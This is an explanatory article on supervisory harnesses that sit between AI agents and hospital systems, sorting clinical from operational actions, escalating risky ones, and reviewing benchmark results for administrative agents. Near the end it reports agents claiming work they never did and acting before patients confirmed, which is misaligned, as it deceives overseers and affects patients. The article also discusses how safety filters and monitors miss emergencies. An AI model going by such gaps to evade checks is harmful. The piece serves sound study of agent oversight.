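# Supervisory harnesses for AI agents in clinical operations: letting routine operational actions run and sending the rest to people

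## What a supervisory harness is and where the idea comes from

A supervisory harness is software that sits between an AI agent and the systems it can act on. In a health system, these include the electronic health record, phone lines, messaging service and appointment schedule. The agent proposes an action, such as moving an appointment or calling a patient who has just left hospital. The harness checks the proposal, then runs it, changes it, blocks it or passes it to a person (escalation). One design, now found in both research papers and commercial products, lets routine administrative steps run without human review and sends anything clinical, risky or unfamiliar to a person.

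### What an agent does in a health system

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model, today usually a large language model, to plan steps and carry them out through software tools. The model receives a task and a list of tools, such as ones for looking up a patient, listing open slots or sending a text, along with the format for requesting each. The model writes a request in that format, ordinary software executes it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write its next request. To rebook a missed appointment, an agent might read the record, query the schedule, text the patient two possible times, interpret a reply such as "Thursday, but not before three", book the slot and leave a note in the record. Staff take no part in these steps unless the system is designed to involve them.

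Community Health Network, an American hospital group, tried something simpler in a small pilot at its urgent care centres inside Walgreens pharmacies. TechTarget's *Are AI agents the key to optimizing online appointment scheduling?* describes agents that detect when a visitor gives up on an online booking, ask how far the person will drive and on which day, and then rank and offer slots. The pilot also revealed a problem that staff had not considered. The booking form includes a small piece of triage, a box where patients confirm that their symptoms are not an emergency, and people who missed it got stuck.

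Most clinical software has only given advice. A drug-interaction alert appears on a screen, and a clinician has to act on it before it affects the patient. An agent can send a text message or fill an appointment slot before anyone reads the log. Becker's Hospital Review similarly distinguishes assistive AI, which produces outputs, from agents, which work independently. A harness restores human review for only some actions, because approving every reminder would take a clerk about as much work as sending them.

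### How a harness differs from training and instructions

Software engineers use the word "harness" more broadly. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, uses it for everything around the model that turns it into a working agent: the loop that calls the model, its memory, its tools, its logs and its permissions. A supervisory harness is the part that handles permissions and approval. Zhou and colleagues found three common ways to involve a person. The software can ask for approval before each consequential action, let the agent act and hold the result for inspection, or let the agent run until a warning sign appears, such as low confidence or an irreversible step.

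Suppose a hospital wants its agent to call each patient at most three times a week. Developers could train the model, adjusting its internal parameters until a fourth call becomes unlikely. Staff could write the limit into the instructions the model reads at the start of each task. The model will usually comply, but the limit is one line among thousands, and a long conversation or an insistent relative can outweigh it. The hospital could also put a counter in the harness. When the model requests a fourth call, the code blocks it, whatever the model's reasons, because the model does not directly control the phone.

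A harness can enforce only rules that someone has been able to write as checks. It is easy to write a check that limits calls to three a week, but much harder to write one that prevents a call when it would frighten the patient. A harness therefore supplements training and instructions. As Zhou and colleagues point out, it also lets the same agent run under different policies in different places with no change to the model, which is useful to a hospital that buys an agent and can't retrain it.

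### The Altitude proposal

*Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, May 2026) sets out a harness of this kind for chronic disease care and names it the "engagement harness". The seven authors work under the name of Altitude, a company in this business. Altitude had raised $5.4 million for AI that helps nurse practitioners handle a wider range of patients, according to STAT News' *As more nurses deliver primary care, an AI startup wants to guide* (2025). The company stands to gain if health systems trust agents with more of the work, which is a reason to treat its estimates with caution.

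The problem behind the paper is real enough. People with high blood pressure or type 2 diabetes can spend months outside their target range although effective drugs exist. Singh and colleagues want software that learns to shorten this "time-to-control", the interval from the first out-of-range reading to a lasting return to target. Some of the delay is clinical, since doctors are often slow to step up treatment. The rest arises because recommended care simply doesn't happen: nobody books the visit, or the patient has no way to get there. The paper expresses the chance that a recommendation is carried out as a product:

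ε = ε_cap × ε_will

Here ε_will is the probability that the clinician acts on the recommendation, and ε_cap is the probability that the organisation then delivers it. If each is 0.7, about half of all recommendations reach the patient. The actuarial modelling that the paper cites uses similar or lower rates, 50% where the programme sits inside a medical practice and 25% where it runs through an insurer.

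Scheduling, reminders and follow-up calls raise ε_cap. One patient with a chronic illness also generates dozens to hundreds of decision points a year, and few clinics could spare the staff to approve each one. These are the reasons for bounded autonomy, which is permission to act without case-by-case approval within limits set in advance. Under the proposal, if a patient has taken two blood pressure drugs for eight weeks with no meaningful fall in blood pressure, the agent increases calls and scheduling on its own and refers the question of changing the drugs to a clinician with raised priority. The harness also holds back any action when the agent's confidence is low, the patient is unlike those in its training data or the possible harm is high.

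There is also a financial motive. Since July 2026, Medicare's ACCESS payment model has paid chronic care providers by outcome. They earn the payment when at least half of their enrolled patients reach a control target or a minimum improvement.

Singh and colleagues have not tested the harness. In their worked example, an agent has 48 hours to reach patients who have just left hospital, and chooses among an AI voice call, a text, a nurse's callback, a home visit and other channels. They present this as a proposed design and state that it is not a complete implementation. They did run a simulation of their learning method, but it did not include the harness or reviewing clinicians. In the best configuration, 42% of the synthetic patients got their diabetes under control, compared with 27% under the simulated clinicians' own habits.

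The simulation also cannot show whether unreviewed outreach is safe, because outreach in it never does harm, such as by sending a message to the wrong person or discouraging a patient from coming in. Each contact raises a patient's chance of taking the medicine that week by 30 percentage points, up to a ceiling, at a trivial cost. Singh and colleagues also estimate that at least 70% of routine scheduling and outreach would run without review in a mature deployment, but they leave testing this to live trials.

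### Older roots

Singh and colleagues cite AI safety research to support the need to supervise an agent from outside. One of their references is a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people watched a program learn to play video games and blocked its disastrous moves until a second model learned to block them. The main ideas are older and come from engineering.

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model of automation that designers of cockpits and control rooms still use. They divided a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and argued that a designer can automate each to a different degree. They described these degrees on a ten-point scale, starting at level 1, where the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion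 if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before acting. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without consulting or informing the person.

Singh and colleagues propose almost exactly level 6 for some standard drug changes. The clinician gets a notice, and the change proceeds if no answer comes in time. A harness chooses the level separately for each proposed action, whereas a designer would typically have fixed one level for a whole function. Parasuraman and colleagues were wary of high automation in risky decisions, partly because people who supervise a mostly reliable machine stop checking it.

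Control engineers developed a similar arrangement. An aircraft or a chemical plant may run better under a complex controller that nobody can fully verify. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, engineers pair that controller with a simple one whose behaviour they can prove safe. A monitor continually checks whether the simple controller could still recover the system from its current state, and switches control to it if the system is about to leave the recoverable states. Because safety depends on the monitor and the simple controller, the complex one can be as sophisticated and opaque as its builders like.

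A clinical harness uses this structure but lacks some of its guarantees. Equations can describe the states from which an aircraft can recover, but no such equations exist for a patient with diabetes, so people have to set the limits by judgment. The fallback is also weaker, because when the harness blocks an action, control passes to a busy nurse or to no one. Failing to make a call can harm a patient just as a bad call can.

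Computer security contributes the principle that no single component should both propose a sensitive action and approve it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writing about AI in software security, traces this to older rules on separating privileges and on independent verification, and shows with some simple probability why independence matters. Let b be the chance that the builder makes an error in a given situation and t the chance that the checker misses it. If the two chances are independent within each situation, the average rate at which errors slip through is

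P = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E stands for the average over all situations and the covariance term measures how far the two parties struggle with the same ones. If an agent errs in 10% of cases and its checker is blind in 10%, independence across cases would let 1% of cases through as undetected errors. If they are the same 10%, every error gets through. A harness that asks a second copy of the agent's own model for approval risks something close to this, while a plain counter or a consent lookup does not share the model's blind spots. Ghanem treats the claim that AI systems built from shared material fail together across building, defending and testing as a hypothesis that still needs direct measurement, although studies of pairs of models point that way.

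### Where hospitals use agents now

Health systems already run agents at scale, mostly for work that doesn't involve dealing with patients. Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, told Becker's Hospital Review that one agent had sorted more than 150,000 IT support tickets in five months and saved an estimated 20,000 staff hours, or about eight minutes a ticket. Another had resolved some 35,000 employees' questions to the human resources department. AI agents do deal with patients in the call centre, where they cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments. These figures are Intermountain's own, and they don't include an error rate.

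The same executives were much more careful about clinical work. Eric Shelley of Northwestern Medicine in Chicago said high-stakes clinical uses were "in the first inning", and Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents by early 2026.

A survey from the autumn shows the same split. Bessemer Venture Partners, an investor, and the consultancy Bain & Company polled 226 executives at care providers, insurers and drug companies. TechTarget's *Health AI offers solid ROI, but threatens workforce cuts* reports that 67% of respondents used semi- or fully autonomous agents for billing and collections and 49% for front-office work, but only 4% for clinical work. The article doesn't make clear how many respondents each percentage is based on, and "semi-autonomous" is a broad term, but these problems probably don't account for so wide a gap. Pennic (2026), in *Bain & Bessemer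 2026 Scorecard Reveals Healthcare AI Delivers 3.5x ROI*, reports that back-office agents in billing also brought the best returns, at four times the investment. On the clinical side, 36% of providers had delayed or cancelled AI projects over regulatory uncertainty, and about half named legal liability as a barrier.

It is harder to say how fast agents are spreading. In December 2025 the research firm KLAS found only one organisation among those it interviewed that used agentic AI, according to HIT Consultant's *KLAS Releases 2025 Healthcare AI Update* (2025). Eleven months later, Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026) reported that 52.7% of 182 healthcare operators had at least one live agentic workflow. Black Book chose its panel deliberately and warns against reading the results as national rates, so comparing the two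 figures doesn't show the rate of growth, though use has surely grown. Only 36.8% of Black Book's respondents rated their organisations very or fully ready to govern the arrangement a supervisory harness is meant to support, in which AI acts within defined policies while people manage the exceptions.

On October 13, 2026, the American Medical Association released a non-binding framework for agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* summarises its central principle as being that an AI system should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through continued performance.

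Vendors are moving agents into work that falls between front-desk administration and clinical care. In November 2026 Luma Health (2026) launched agents that call or text patients before colonoscopies, knee replacements and other procedures, follow each hospital's protocol and "send anything clinical to a nurse". The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences and Mile Bluff Medical Center already use them for colonoscopy preparation. At Mile Bluff, by the company's count, half of the patients got fully ready without a phone call from staff. A nurse manager at Arkansas recalled that nurses' calls used to cover the steps of the preparation, general questions, and which medicines to hold before the procedure. When a patient asks the agent which medicines to hold, the question may call for a line from the hospital's protocol or for a clinical decision, and the software has to distinguish between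 the two.

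## Telling clinical actions from operational ones

A harness that lets operational actions run and sends clinical ones to people needs a rule for telling them apart. Singh and colleagues give one as a formal definition. They write the agent's action space, meaning everything it can choose to do, as

A = A_clin ∪ A_ops

and describe this as a partition, so every action falls into exactly one of the two sets. The clinical set, A_clin, contains actions that target the patient's condition directly, such as starting a drug or adjusting its dose, ordering laboratory tests, referring to a specialist and working up a diagnosis. The operational set, A_ops, contains actions that target whether and when those clinical actions happen. Scheduling, confirming appointments, contacting patients and chasing up steps that nobody has completed all belong here. In the Altitude harness only an operational action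 can run without any clinician being asked, so a wrong label can remove the only human check.

### The causal argument for two sets

Singh and colleagues distinguish clinical from operational actions by how they affect the patient's health. Prescribing an SGLT2 inhibitor, a diabetes drug that also protects the heart and kidneys, is a clinical action because the drug acts directly on the body. A phone call is operational because it only makes the patient more likely to attend an appointment, where the doctor may then prescribe the drug. On this account, operational actions affect outcomes only by changing whether clinical actions happen.

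If that is right, the effect of an operational action is a product:

effect = (change in the chance that the clinical action happens) × (effect of the clinical action)

Suppose, for illustration, that a check-up would spare 5 in every 100 patients a hospital stay, and that wrongly cancelling it cuts the chance of attending from 80% to 20%. The cancellation then causes 0.6 × 5, or 3, extra hospital stays per 100 patients. An operational action can therefore matter nearly as much as the care it gives access to, and the causal claim does not establish that it is safe to leave unreviewed.

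Most research on reinforcement learning in healthcare, in which software learns a policy from rewards, puts all actions in a single set. Singh and colleagues argue that this makes it impossible to separate the quality of a decision from the quality of its delivery. If a system recommends a drug change for 100 patients and only 20 improve, the drug may have been a poor choice, or most of the patients may never have received it. A learner that can't distinguish these cases might abandon a good drug when a phone call would have fixed the problem. Singh and colleagues argue that the single set also hides that the organisation's capacity limits outreach, while clinicians' willingness limits drug changes.

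The argument is plausible, but Singh and colleagues haven't tested it. Every action in their simulation combines one of three medication levels with either outreach or no outreach, and they compare ways of training the agent but not split and merged action sets. A single list that still recorded each call and each prescription separately would also keep much of the information they want. More importantly, they drew the line to help a learning algorithm work out what caused an improvement, but the harness uses it as a safety boundary.

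The causal claim is too simple for that job. The definition sorts actions by what they target, but the claim is about their effects, and a call meant only to fill an appointment slot can still frighten a patient or wrongly reassure one. Some operational steps are also closely tied to clinical ones. Booking a blood test is operational, for example, although ordering it is clinical. Singh and colleagues count a refilled prescription as a success of operational work, but whether software may renew a prescription is disputed enough that Utah ran a pilot on it.

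### Sorting by harm, reversibility and delay

Other researchers sort by how much harm an error could do. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, reviewed 223 studies and set out four risk tiers:

- R0: administrative and operational work
- R1: information given to patients
- R2: support for clinical decisions
- R3: direct intervention, or action where time is critical

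A reminder call fits both R0 and R1, because it is administrative work that also gives a patient information. Xu and colleagues put hospital automation, which includes scheduling, in R0, and they list "appointment mismatch" among its known errors. They also found only limited evidence that clinicians had helped evaluate such systems. The low rating is therefore based more on the type of work than on follow-up of patients affected by mismatched appointments.

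In *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, Pan, Liu and Liu (2026) borrow the idea of a scope of practice, the set of tasks that a professional's training and licence permit. Their "automation scope of practice" also has four tiers, but the numbers don't rise with risk. Tier 0 is work that nobody may delegate to software, such as a final diagnosis or a chemotherapy dose. In tier 1 the software drafts and summarises, and in tier 2 it offers analysis that a physician must explicitly accept. Tier 3 covers steps that software may carry out under preset rules, with an audit trail and criteria for escalation. These steps include follow-up scheduling, monitoring reminders and help in prioritising stable outpatient referrals, the last of which has obvious clinical content.

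In this scheme, a task moves to a more restrictive tier if the patient is unstable, the data are incomplete, the case falls outside the conditions in which the institution validated the software, or an error would be hard to reverse. For example, a tier 3 reminder goes to a person when the patient's status changes. Pan and colleagues offer the scheme as a reasoned viewpoint and have no data on whether the tiers predict harm.

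People also mean different things by "operational". Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, would let agents carry out low-risk operational tasks automatically, as Altitude would. Their examples are watching laboratory values, spotting missing tests, organising records, drafting documents and prompting staff, none of which involves contacting a patient. Under their proposal, even suggesting a kidney consultation needs a clinician's confirmation, and they expect stricter thresholds in intensive care than in long-term monitoring. A hospital with the policy "operational actions run unreviewed" could therefore end up with a very different agent depending on whose list of operational actions it used.

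An action's place in the workflow is also a poor guide to how strongly it affects a decision. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026) classifies the effect of a piece of agent software on clinical decisions as none, informs, influences or drives, and scores the software's autonomy separately. A tool that can only summarise a record has almost no power to act, but a doctor may still base a decision on its summary.

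Reversibility is an attractive test because software can often check it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses it to rank twelve classes of agent action, from reading data up to creating further agents and granting them credentials. By this ranking alone, an agent that reads data with full autonomy is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) similarly lets an agent take narrow, reversible actions that the care plan already authorises, but requires a recorded approval for more consequential ones. The approval must state who gave it, in what role, for what scope and until when. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, also found reversibility among the safeguards that earlier papers proposed.

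An action that can be undone in a database may still affect the patient irreversibly. Staff can restore a cancelled booking in seconds if the slot is still free, but if someone else has taken it, the patient can lose weeks waiting for another. A text message sent to the wrong phone cannot be taken back, even though sending texts looks routine.

A hospital design in *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems* (2026) deals with waiting more directly by raising bed assignment and imaging reports from medium to high risk when they breach a time limit. Coding, claims and documentation stay at medium. Bed assignment is operational under the two-set definition, but this design rates it high risk when it is late.

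### How software finds the line

All these schemes depend on the software correctly identifying the type of request. It has to do this from the patient's words, which may mix a booking, a worry and a question about tablets in one sentence.

CareConnect, a booking agent from the American University of Beirut, uses fixed patterns to tell clinical requests from operational ones. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that compares each incoming message with lists of English and Arabic patterns before it reaches the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024). If a message matches an emergency pattern, the patient gets a prepared reply directing them to emergency help. Requests for medical advice or a diagnosis get a standard refusal that refers the patient to a qualified professional. The language model doesn't receive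 any of these messages.

Messages that pass the filter go to the model, which has eight tools. They find open slots, book, reschedule and cancel appointments, list the patient's own appointments, list the clinic's doctors, send email confirmations, and search documents about things like parking and test preparation. Ordinary code checks each tool request before running it, and a cancellation needs the patient's explicit confirmation. No tool prescribes a drug or orders a test, so the agent cannot take those clinical actions however a patient words the request. The model's replies are much harder to limit, because it can write anything once a message passes the filter.

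Hasan and colleagues tested the system in an invented clinic with 30 patients and 60 healthcare providers. They wrote 680 synthetic scenarios, each with the expected tool requests and a list of forbidden behaviours, and scored the results automatically.

| Type of scenario | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bookings | 145 of 160 | 90.6% |
| Changes and cancellations | 115 of 130 | 88.5% |
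| Requests for information | 120 of 130 | 92.3% |
| Safety | 144 of 150 | 96.0% |
| Edge cases | 100 of 110 | 90.9% |
| All | 624 of 680 | 91.8% |

The median reply took 2.2 seconds, and a booking cost about 3 cents, compared with an estimated 75 cents for a receptionist. Hasan and colleagues took the receptionist's cost and 85% success rate from industry figures and did not test people on the same scenarios.

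Six of the 150 safety scenarios failed, and the paper doesn't identify them. It describes the emergencies, requests for advice and requests for diagnosis as correctly handled. That would leave only the fourth kind of safety scenario, enforcing the limits of the agent's role, but Hasan and colleagues don't say that the failures were there. They break down all 56 failures by cause, which doesn't show which safety scenarios failed. They attribute 21 to conflicting constraints, 18 to the model losing track of long conversations, 11 to ambiguous dates, and 6 to rare problems such as malformed input and two people competing for a slot. A hospital buying the agent would need to know which scenarios failed, because a missed emergency is a very different failure from a clumsy refusal.

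Even as a plain failure rate, six in 150 is imprecise. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 8%, which accounts only for chance variation among scenarios like these. Real patients are likely to phrase things in ways the test's designers did not think of.

Pattern matching will catch "chest pain" if the phrase is on its list, but it will probably miss "It feels like an elephant is sitting on me" or "my husband has gone grey and sweaty". It can also miss misspellings and Arabic typed in Latin letters, which is common on WhatsApp, one of CareConnect's channels. A filter that checks messages one at a time will miss a patient who mentions a sore arm, then nausea, then breathlessness across three messages. Pattern matching can also raise false alarms, for example on "I've had no chest pain since the operation". Hasan and colleagues call their patterns high-precision, meaning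 that most alarms are real. But designers usually achieve this by keeping patterns narrow, which makes them miss more emergencies.

*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Healink, a system for patients who have left hospital. The team developed it with Distinct Healthcare, a clinic group in Shenzhen. Its Safety Router similarly sorts messages as they arrive, using four classes. Chest pain, severe bleeding, anaphylaxis and suicidal thoughts go immediately to a human clinician. Empty, irrelevant or malicious messages end the session. Scheduling and billing go to non-clinical handlers, and routine questions about recovery go to the AI model. The emergency triggers are hard-coded, so the model cannot override an escalation.

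Handing the case to a clinician is stronger than CareConnect's prepared reply, as long as a clinician is there to receive it. The fixed triggers don't depend on the language model, but they still depend on the patient's words, so Guan and colleagues go too far when they write that the design protects vulnerable patients however they phrase their message. Another part of Healink ends the session if a patient describes symptoms that don't fit the known diagnosis, to prevent answers based on the wrong record. If a patient reports a new and unrelated symptom after discharge and the router doesn't recognise it as an emergency, this check may close the conversation, even though a clinician would want to hear about the symptom.

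Guan and colleagues' tests provide little evidence on this. They scored answers to 400 real follow-up questions for quality. In a blinded comparison of 85 cases, physicians gave the best version of Healink 4.93 points out of 6 and the doctors' original replies 4.33. All the questions were typed first messages from patients with an established diagnosis. The scores therefore don't measure how often the router misses an emergency, and no test case had one come up halfway through a conversation.

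Hippocratic AI, a company whose voice agents phone patients, checks throughout the call instead. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes more than thirty supervisor models that work alongside the main model, which talks to the patient. Some of them only look for cases that need a person. In audits of live calls, the main model alone made escalation errors 7.4% of the time, and the full system 0.07%, though the company was measuring its own product. This approach can pick up indirect speech that a pattern list would miss, but it gives up the certainty of fixed code.

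### Cases that cross the line

Suppose an agent calls a man to remind him of Thursday's blood pressure check, and he says he'll be there if the tightness in his chest lets up. The harness was right to approve the call as operational. The agent's next tool request may be to confirm the appointment, which is operational too. A harness that checks only tool requests will approve both and miss the urgent symptom, which appears only in the transcript. Healink's triggers include chest pain, but might not match "tightness". Under Pan and colleagues' scheme, the man's status has changed and the case should go to a person, but the software has to detect the change first.

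Calls like this are common enough to plan for. Mukherjee and colleagues report that patients mention a symptom in 2.74% of scheduling calls, which would be about 27 calls a day for a health system making 1,000. Most of those symptoms are presumably not emergencies.

An agent that recognises a symptom also has to follow it up. In *When Patients Cut In*, Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (2026) studied how a voice agent handles interruptions from patients during follow-up calls after cataract surgery. They simulated the calls with four fast language models of the kind that phone systems use. In one test, the patient asked about sensitivity to light, then changed the subject before the agent had said which symptoms needed urgent help. All four models failed to deliver the full answer in all 30 trials. Without the interruption, three of them never failed and the fourth failed 4 times in 30. In the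 example shown in the paper, the agent answers the new question and never returns to the warning.

This was close to a worst case. When Ellis and colleagues reviewed 35 real calls, they found 27 overlaps at important moments, and only 3 were abrupt changes of subject like this one. Models also seem to have the opposite difficulty, with information that arrives late. The main finding of *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), a study of emergency triage conversations, is in its title. If models cling to the first complaint in a triage interview, they may do the same in a call that began as a reminder, but this needs testing. The study's list of warning signs includes vague ones, such as feeling unwell without being able to say where, which no short list of patterns would catch.

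A postponed visit raises a different problem, because the conversation may contain no warning. A woman asks to move her follow-up appointment from Tuesday to three weeks later, and the agent finds a slot. The request is operational under the two-set definition, R0 in the survey's tiers, and easy to reverse in the database. For a yearly check, the delay is probably fine. But if she left hospital four days ago with heart failure, the visit may be when someone notices that she is retaining fluid, and delaying it three weeks amounts to a clinical decision. One workable rule would be for clinicians to set a latest acceptable date when they order a follow-up. The agent could then move the visit freely up to that date and send requests for any later date to a person. The harness would only have to compare two dates, which it can do reliably, rather than make a vague judgment about risk.

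The same test preparation instructions can be operational for one patient and clinical for another. CareConnect treats instructions for common blood tests, including fasting, as facility information, like parking and opening hours. Most people can follow them safely, but someone who takes insulin and skips breakfast may develop dangerously low blood sugar. If that patient asks whether to take the morning dose, the filter should refuse and send them to a professional. If they only ask how to prepare, they may get the general leaflet and no warning. Xu and colleagues' scale would put the leaflet in R1, as information for patients, but the risk comes from the patient's medication. A harness could check the medication list for insulin before letting the agent send the leaflet.

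These cases suggest that the label can't depend only on the action, as it does in the two-set definition, ℓ(a). Pan and colleagues' tiers are closer to ℓ(a, s), where s is the patient's state, including the diagnosis, the medicines and how long the patient has already waited. The chest-tightness call needs ℓ(a, s, h), where h is the conversation so far, and the harness has to recompute the label whenever the patient says something new. Altitude's proposal accounts for some of this context outside the label by sending decisions about patients with active acute problems to a clinician. That helps only if the acute problem is already in the record, and the man on the phone has just mentioned his for the first time.

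Sorting by action is still a useful starting point because code can enforce it exactly, whereas any judgment about a conversation will sometimes be wrong. The safer way to combine the two is to let the patient's state and words make the routing stricter but never looser. A drug change would then stay with a clinician however calm the call, and a reminder would stop counting as operational as soon as the patient mentioned a symptom. This rule takes staff time, because someone has to handle the 27 calls a day, most of which will turn out to be about minor complaints such as a sore knee or a cold.

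## What goes wrong when operational actions run unreviewed

The harm from unreviewed actions depends on how often they go wrong and how bad the results are. Designs that let scheduling, reminders and paperwork run without review mostly rest on the assumption that mistakes will have mild results. Mistakes must also be fairly rare, because an agent may take thousands of these actions a week.

### Long administrative jobs

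In the spring of 2026, agents failed most long administrative jobs when nobody helped them. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 75 jobs, 25 from each of three areas of American healthcare. In prior authorization, a provider asks for the approval that an insurer requires before paying for a treatment. In utilization management, the insurer's nurses and doctors review these requests. In care management, a nurse contacts and assesses a patient with long-term needs, then writes a care plan.

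The agent works in a simulator of 20 healthcare apps, using 87 software tools, and can consult a handbook of 1,290 documents on procedures, insurance rules and medical policy. People needed 21 steps on average to finish a job and never more than 40. To pass, the agent must leave the simulated records in the right state and its written work must pass grading by a language model, with no partial credit for a job that is nearly right.

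Chen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and agent software, giving each combination three tries at each job. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, succeeded in 28.0% of tries. It succeeded on all three tries for only 18.7% of jobs, and no other combination did better on that measure. The grading is somewhat uncertain, since the 28.0% fell to 21.8% when a different language model graded the same work.

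Two harder versions produced much lower scores. In the first, an agent had to clear all 25 jobs in an area in a single session, and the success rate averaged 3.8% across two agents and the three areas. In the sessions the researchers inspected, the agents typically had 21 cases open at once, saved partial work and finished few of them. A hospital could avoid much of this by starting a fresh session for each case. The failures in the second version are harder to avoid. One agent acted for the provider and another for the insurer on 23 prior authorization jobs, and the success rate fell from 30.4% to zero.

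A language model drafted the jobs, then people worked through them and healthcare workers reviewed them. The launch press release, *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows* (2026), describes them as "real clinical cases", but they are realistic exercises, and nobody knows how closely the failure rate matches that of a real back office.

A second test gave a similar result with a different kind of agent, one that reads a screen and clicks. After watching hospital staff for more than 100 hours, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *HealthAdminBench*, built imitations of a health record, two insurers' websites and a fax system. They wrote 135 tasks on prior authorizations, denied claims and orders for medical equipment, and divided them into 1,698 separately checked subtasks. The best agent completed 36.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4, using OpenAI's own computer-use software,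 had the highest subtask score at 82.8% but completed only 26.7% of the tasks.

Bedi and colleagues traced most failures to three behaviors. Agents did not go back for information when they later needed it, avoided downloading and uploading files, and lost track of details they had not written down. Some tasks also required the agent to stop because a document was missing or invalid. An agent that continues anyway creates work for someone else, and the patient may wait longer for a wheelchair or oxygen.

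### Scores since the spring

Newer models finish more of these jobs, though changes in the test setup account for part of the rise.

| Test | Model | Whole tasks finished | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0% | Average of three tries |
| χ-Bench | Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.3% | General written procedure added, one try |
| χ-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 54.7% | Case-specific checklists in two areas, one try |
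| HealthAdminBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.3% | Screenshots, Anthropic's computer-use tool |
| HealthAdminBench | Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 | 51.9% | Anthropic's own version of the test, one try |

The two later χ-Bench scores come from *When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026). Johnson and Naimi gave Opus 5 a checklist for each prior authorization and insurer review, stating what a finished job should contain. They drew it from the case's policy and published standards, without looking at the answer key. A hospital would have to produce such a checklist for every case. Opus 5 succeeded in 41 of 75 single tries, which leaves a range of roughly 43% to 65% from chance alone. The gains were also uneven. Opus 5 passed 72% of prior authorization jobs but only 36% of insurer reviews, below the 41.3% that Opus 4.6 managed without the checklists.

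Johnson and Naimi also tried adding one sentence telling the agent to reread everything it had saved and confirm it was there. With a less capable model, successes rose from 2 to 4 out of 20. Two extra successes could easily be luck, but the instruction takes almost no effort to add and addresses a common failure.

Steel.dev, which keeps a public table of agent scores, lists the 51.9% results from June for HealthAdminBench. Anthropic ran those tests itself, gave the agents a guide to each website, and warns that the scores are not directly comparable with the published ones. The models can be compared with each other, since all had the same setup. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 45.2% of tasks, Claude Mythos Preview finished 47.4%, and Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 each finished 51.9%. The gap between the lowest and highest scores is nine tasks out of 135, with one try per model, so some of it may be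 luck. The setup can matter much more than the model. In Bedi and colleagues' standard software, Opus 4.6 went from 14.8% to 51.9% when it received a structured text description of the screen instead of a screenshot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its card for Opus 5 list no result on this test, but both of these later models would probably score higher.

Better software around the model also helps. In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) added a harness that gathers evidence, tracks progress, checks results and controls permissions. They tested eight agents on three sets of healthcare tasks, including HealthAdminBench. In 19 of the 24 combinations of agent and task set, the harness raised the share of tasks completed at least once in three tries. This measure is generous for operational work, because an agent that gets a patient's booking wrong may not get two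 more tries.

### What long jobs reveal about short ones

Booking a visit takes a few steps, so a low score on a 21-step job doesn't mean that an agent will botch most bookings. If each step succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of finishing n steps is

P(finish) = qⁿ

A 28% success rate over 21 steps corresponds to a per-step success rate, q, of about 0.94, which would give a three-step booking an 83% chance of success. If the 21-step rate is 54.7%, q is about 0.97 and the booking would succeed about 92% of the time.

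However, the HealthAdminBench scores show that the independence assumption is wrong. The benchmark's tasks average 12.6 subtasks. An agent that gets 82.8% of subtasks right would finish only about 9% of tasks if its errors were independent, but GPT-5.4 finished 26.7%. Its errors cluster in certain tasks, so it handles some kinds of case well and fails repeatedly on others. A hospital therefore learns more from a list of the cases that go wrong than from an average score.

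The steps differ in kind as well as number. Chen and colleagues sorted 5,886 failed attempts by cause and attributed 35.4% to clinical reasoning, such as misapplying a medical criterion to a patient. Booking a routine visit needs little clinical reasoning. On HealthAdminBench, the two best agents found the required information in about 96% of subtasks but got only 61% and 77% of the clinical reasoning right. Steel.dev notes that agents pass 90% on the benchmark when they receive step-by-step instructions. A hospital can write such instructions much more easily for moving an appointment than for appealing a denied claim.

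Some failures from the long jobs could easily occur in short ones. In χ-Bench, 23.3% of failures came from never taking a required final action, such as submitting the request. An agent can make the same mistake by agreeing on a time with a patient and never saving the booking. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents that deal directly with patients, some agents acted before the patient had confirmed, failed to check that a tool had worked, or reported work they had never done. Weaker agents mostly claimed work they hadn't done, while stronger ones skipped confirmations. Agents at all levels occasionally booked the wrong type of visit, such as putting a patient who had asked for a phone call in a video queue.

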